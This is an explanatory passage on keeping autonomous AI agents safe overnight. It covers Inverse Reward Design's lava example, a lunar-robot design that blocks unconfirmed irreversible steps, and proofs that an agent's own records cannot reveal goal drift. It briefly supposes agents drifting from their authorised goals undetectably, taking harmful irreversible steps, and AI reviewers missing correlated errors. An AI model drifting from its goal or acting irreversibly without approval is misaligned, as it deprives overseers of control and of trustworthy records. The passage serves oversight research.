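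This argument looks different than it did in 2019 because language models, which learn from a huge amount of human writing, can usually state that people don't want their vases broken. It is less certain that an agent will apply such knowledge at step 300 of a task about something else. Knowing how people usually behave also isn't always enough. If a user asks an agent to free disk space and it finds a large folder called "old_results", the agent can't infer from general customs whether that user still needs it.

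The comparison with contracts is weaker in one respect, because an agent working alone at night can't renegotiate its instructions until morning. Two companies can renegotiate when they discover a gap in their contract, and a good contract often includes a procedure for this. The agent's instructions therefore have to include a rule for handling gaps as well as rules for the task.

### Lava that nobody mentioned

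*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues, treats a designer's stated goal as evidence of what they wanted in the situations they had in mind, and as little or no evidence of what they wanted in other situations.

In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer writes a reward for dirt, grass and the target, and tests it in places that contain nothing else. When the robot later meets lava, the reward does not cover it, so a robot that follows the reward literally treats lava as harmless and drives across.

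The alternative is to ask which true goals could have led the designer to write that reward:

P(true goal | stated goal) ∝ P(stated goal | true goal, foreseen situations) × P(true goal).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how likely each true goal seemed before the designer wrote anything. The middle term rests on the assumption that designers are more likely to write a reward if it would have produced good results in the situations they foresaw. A true goal that made dirt terrible becomes improbable because the designer would have seen the robot drive on dirt in tests and changed the reward. But no test contained lava, so every possible value of lava fits the stated reward equally well.

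Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each square of dirt it crosses. One route has ten squares of dirt, and a shorter one has four squares of dirt and three of lava. The robot considers three equally likely values for a square of lava: −100, 0 and +100 points.

| How the robot decides | Dirt route | Lava route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the reward literally (lava = 0) | −10 | −4 | Lava |
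| Averages the three possible values | −10 | −4 | Lava |
| Assumes the worst of the three | −10 | −304 | Dirt |

To avoid the lava here, the robot has to be cautious as well as uncertain, because the good and bad possibilities would otherwise cancel out. In the 2017 paper, it exercises caution by planning for bad cases among the goals that remain plausible.

A robot that assumes the worst of everything new would also avoid useful things, such as a newly built bridge. An agent on a computer meets new kinds of file and website all the time, so it would get little done if it avoided them all. The method also needs a list of features, such as "lava", that the robot can recognise, and it relies on designers testing their goals sensibly.

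Later researchers looked for more evidence about what people want. Mindermann and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, had the software ask the designer to choose between possible goals. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate goal for each test situation and combined the results. Designers do this before the machine starts work, so both methods suit a machine that will be out of reach. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah and colleagues (2019) took evidence from the surroundings instead. If a vase is still intact in a room where people live, they have probably taken care not to break it.

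### Steps that nobody can undo

An agent can be less cautious about an unfamiliar step if somebody can undo it. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot design based on this principle. A language model plans the robot's work at an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole, and a separate program decides whether each step may go ahead.

In one mission, a power unit has failed because of a bad module, and the spare in the inventory turns out to be useless. There are good modules in other units that are still live, but removing one permanently damages its connector, so the robot needs approval from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, nearly all of it for a flight controller to review the request. Earth will soon set below the horizon and won't rise again for 13 days.

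The program lets the robot take a reversible step unless the program has confirmed that one of the step's conditions is false. For example, the robot can go to the shelf where the inventory lists a spare, and if the shelf is empty, it has lost only a little time. The program allows an irreversible step only when it has confirmed that every condition is true, including, for live modules, approval from Earth. If a condition is unknown, the program finds the quickest set of measurements that would settle it.

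The program treats only measurements and replies from Earth as knowledge, not the inventory or the language model's statements. Huang and colleagues can therefore prove that, if the measurements are correct, no irreversible step starts when its conditions are false, however bad the plan. A mistaken plan can waste time, but it can't change the program's knowledge.

They compared this rule with two others. One requires every condition to be known before the agent takes any step. The other allows any step whose conditions aren't known to be false. The table gives the share of 21,000 simplified trials per rule, all with correct measurements, that included a harmful irreversible step. The last two columns instead come from 27 detailed simulations per rule, with the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the planner.

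| Rule | Trials with a harmful step | Median mission time (s) | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm conditions before every step | 0% | 1,098 | 25 of 27 |
| Confirm only before irreversible steps | 0% | 991 | 25 of 27 |
| Act unless a condition is known to be false | 7% | 801 | 24 of 27 |

Across the 58 detailed simulations of the new design, the language model, while working normally, proposed an irreversible step with an unconfirmed condition 19 times. The experimenters inserted four more such proposals, and the program held back all 23. Under the most permissive rule, the robot carried out all 21 similar proposals it received, and eight did harm. In six of those eight, the robot released cargo onto a full stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground.

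In 17 of 19 cases the check took a single 5.7-second reading of a label, but preparing for it could take much longer. In one delivery the robot had already picked up the cargo and needed empty jaws to read the label, so it had to put the cargo back, read the label and pick the cargo up again, which took about eight minutes.

The program also handled the approaching loss of contact. In one set of runs, Earth set after 925 seconds, so a request had to leave by 616.5 seconds for the answer to arrive in time. In two runs, the request left early enough and the repair was completed. In the third, the model didn't propose the request until 723.5 seconds, and the program stopped the mission with the module still in place.

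Older methods, which follow procedures written in advance, completed none of the seven missions that involved unexpected conditions, while the new design completed 20 of 21 runs on them. After engineers diagnosed the problems and revised the procedures, the older methods completed either four or all six of the six missions that were retried, depending on the method. Writing the steps in advance is still the better choice when people know what will happen, because the older methods finished routine deliveries in about 470 seconds, compared with 1,201 for the new design.

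All of these tests ran in simulation, and the mission clock stopped while the language model worked. In a typical run of the new design, planning took another 744 seconds, which a real robot would have to fit in before Earth set. Sensor errors also gradually weaken the guarantee. No trials contained a harmful step when 2% of readings were wrong, but 2 in 1,000 did when 5% were wrong.

The line between reversible and irreversible steps was also less clear than the rule requires, because a normally reversible action may be irreversible if it fails. The design treats picking up an item as reversible, but the robot dropped things 10 times in 196 pick-and-place actions and could not pick anything up from the ground. Five of the 58 runs failed this way.

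On the Moon base, engineers could list the irreversible actions, and there were only two, but nobody can make a complete list for an agent that may run any command on a computer. Its user can still reduce the number of irreversible actions, for example by making a backup before the agent starts. An agent that works on a copy of a database can do little lasting harm until someone replaces the original with that copy.

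### What an agent's own records can't show

In the morning, the user may have thousands of lines of records to read. Another program could read them instead, but Li and colleagues argue that in some cases no program can reliably confirm that the agent was still pursuing the right goal.

Suppose an agent keeps to its authorised goal in one run and drifts from it in another, but both runs leave exactly the same records. A program that reads only the records must give both runs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding more programs that read the same records doesn't help.

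For example, a user tells an agent to send a report to the accounts department, and the agent takes the address from a contact list. If someone had changed that address the day before, the report would go to a stranger, but the agent's records would still show the right instruction, a plausible address and a successful delivery. Somebody would have to check the address against a source outside those records to find the mistake, perhaps by telephoning the department.

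The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that some judgments need information from outside the records, which could come from a sensor or a trusted database instead of a person. Li and colleagues accept that people can automate such checks. They base their case for human judgment on a separate claim about authority, that only people or institutions may decide what the goal should be. The proof also applies only when two such runs are possible. It doesn't apply, for example, when the task is to produce a mathematical proof that a computer can check, because checking the result shows whether the agent succeeded.

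A second proof, based on Alan Turing's work on computation, shows that no program can decide for every possible system whether it will keep its goal forever. This matters less for an overnight task, which has a time limit and so doesn't need a permanent guarantee.

A more practical part of their paper calculates how far apart checks can be. If each step is correct with probability p, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that L steps in a row are all correct is at least p^L. For this to stay above a target τ, the longest stretch between checks is

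L = ln τ ÷ ln p, rounded down.

With p = 0.95 and a target of 50%, this gives 13 steps. If each step takes ten minutes, someone would have to check the agent every two hours and ten minutes. With the same target, a user who wanted to leave it alone for an eight-hour night (48 steps) would need an agent that gets each step right 98.6% of the time. A target of 90% would require 99.8%.

Another part of the same calculation makes frequent checks look less useful. Li and colleagues consider a task of 100 steps and a checker who corrects 99% of the errors present at each check. The chance that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8% with a check every 13 steps, and at most 1% with a single check at the end. The first figure is higher because more checks give the checker more chances to miss an error, and it includes misses that a later check corrects. But the calculation assumes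 that a checker can correct 100 steps of work as easily as 13, and that none of those steps was irreversible. Where either assumption is false, a check before the damage occurs is more useful than one in the morning.

A second AI model could check the work during the night, but it may miss the same errors as the first. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 10% of its tasks, and the reviewing model misses 10% of errors in general. If the two fail independently, 1% of tasks end with an uncaught error. If the reviewer misses 40% of this agent's errors because both models learned from similar data, the figure is 4%. Ghanem proposes measuring this ratio, here 4 to 1, instead of assuming that a model from another company is independent.

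People aren't always a better check. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Some reviewers missed the AI's errors, and some changed correct answers into wrong ones. A user who wants to rely on a morning review could test it by planting a few errors in the agent's work and counting how many the reviewer finds.
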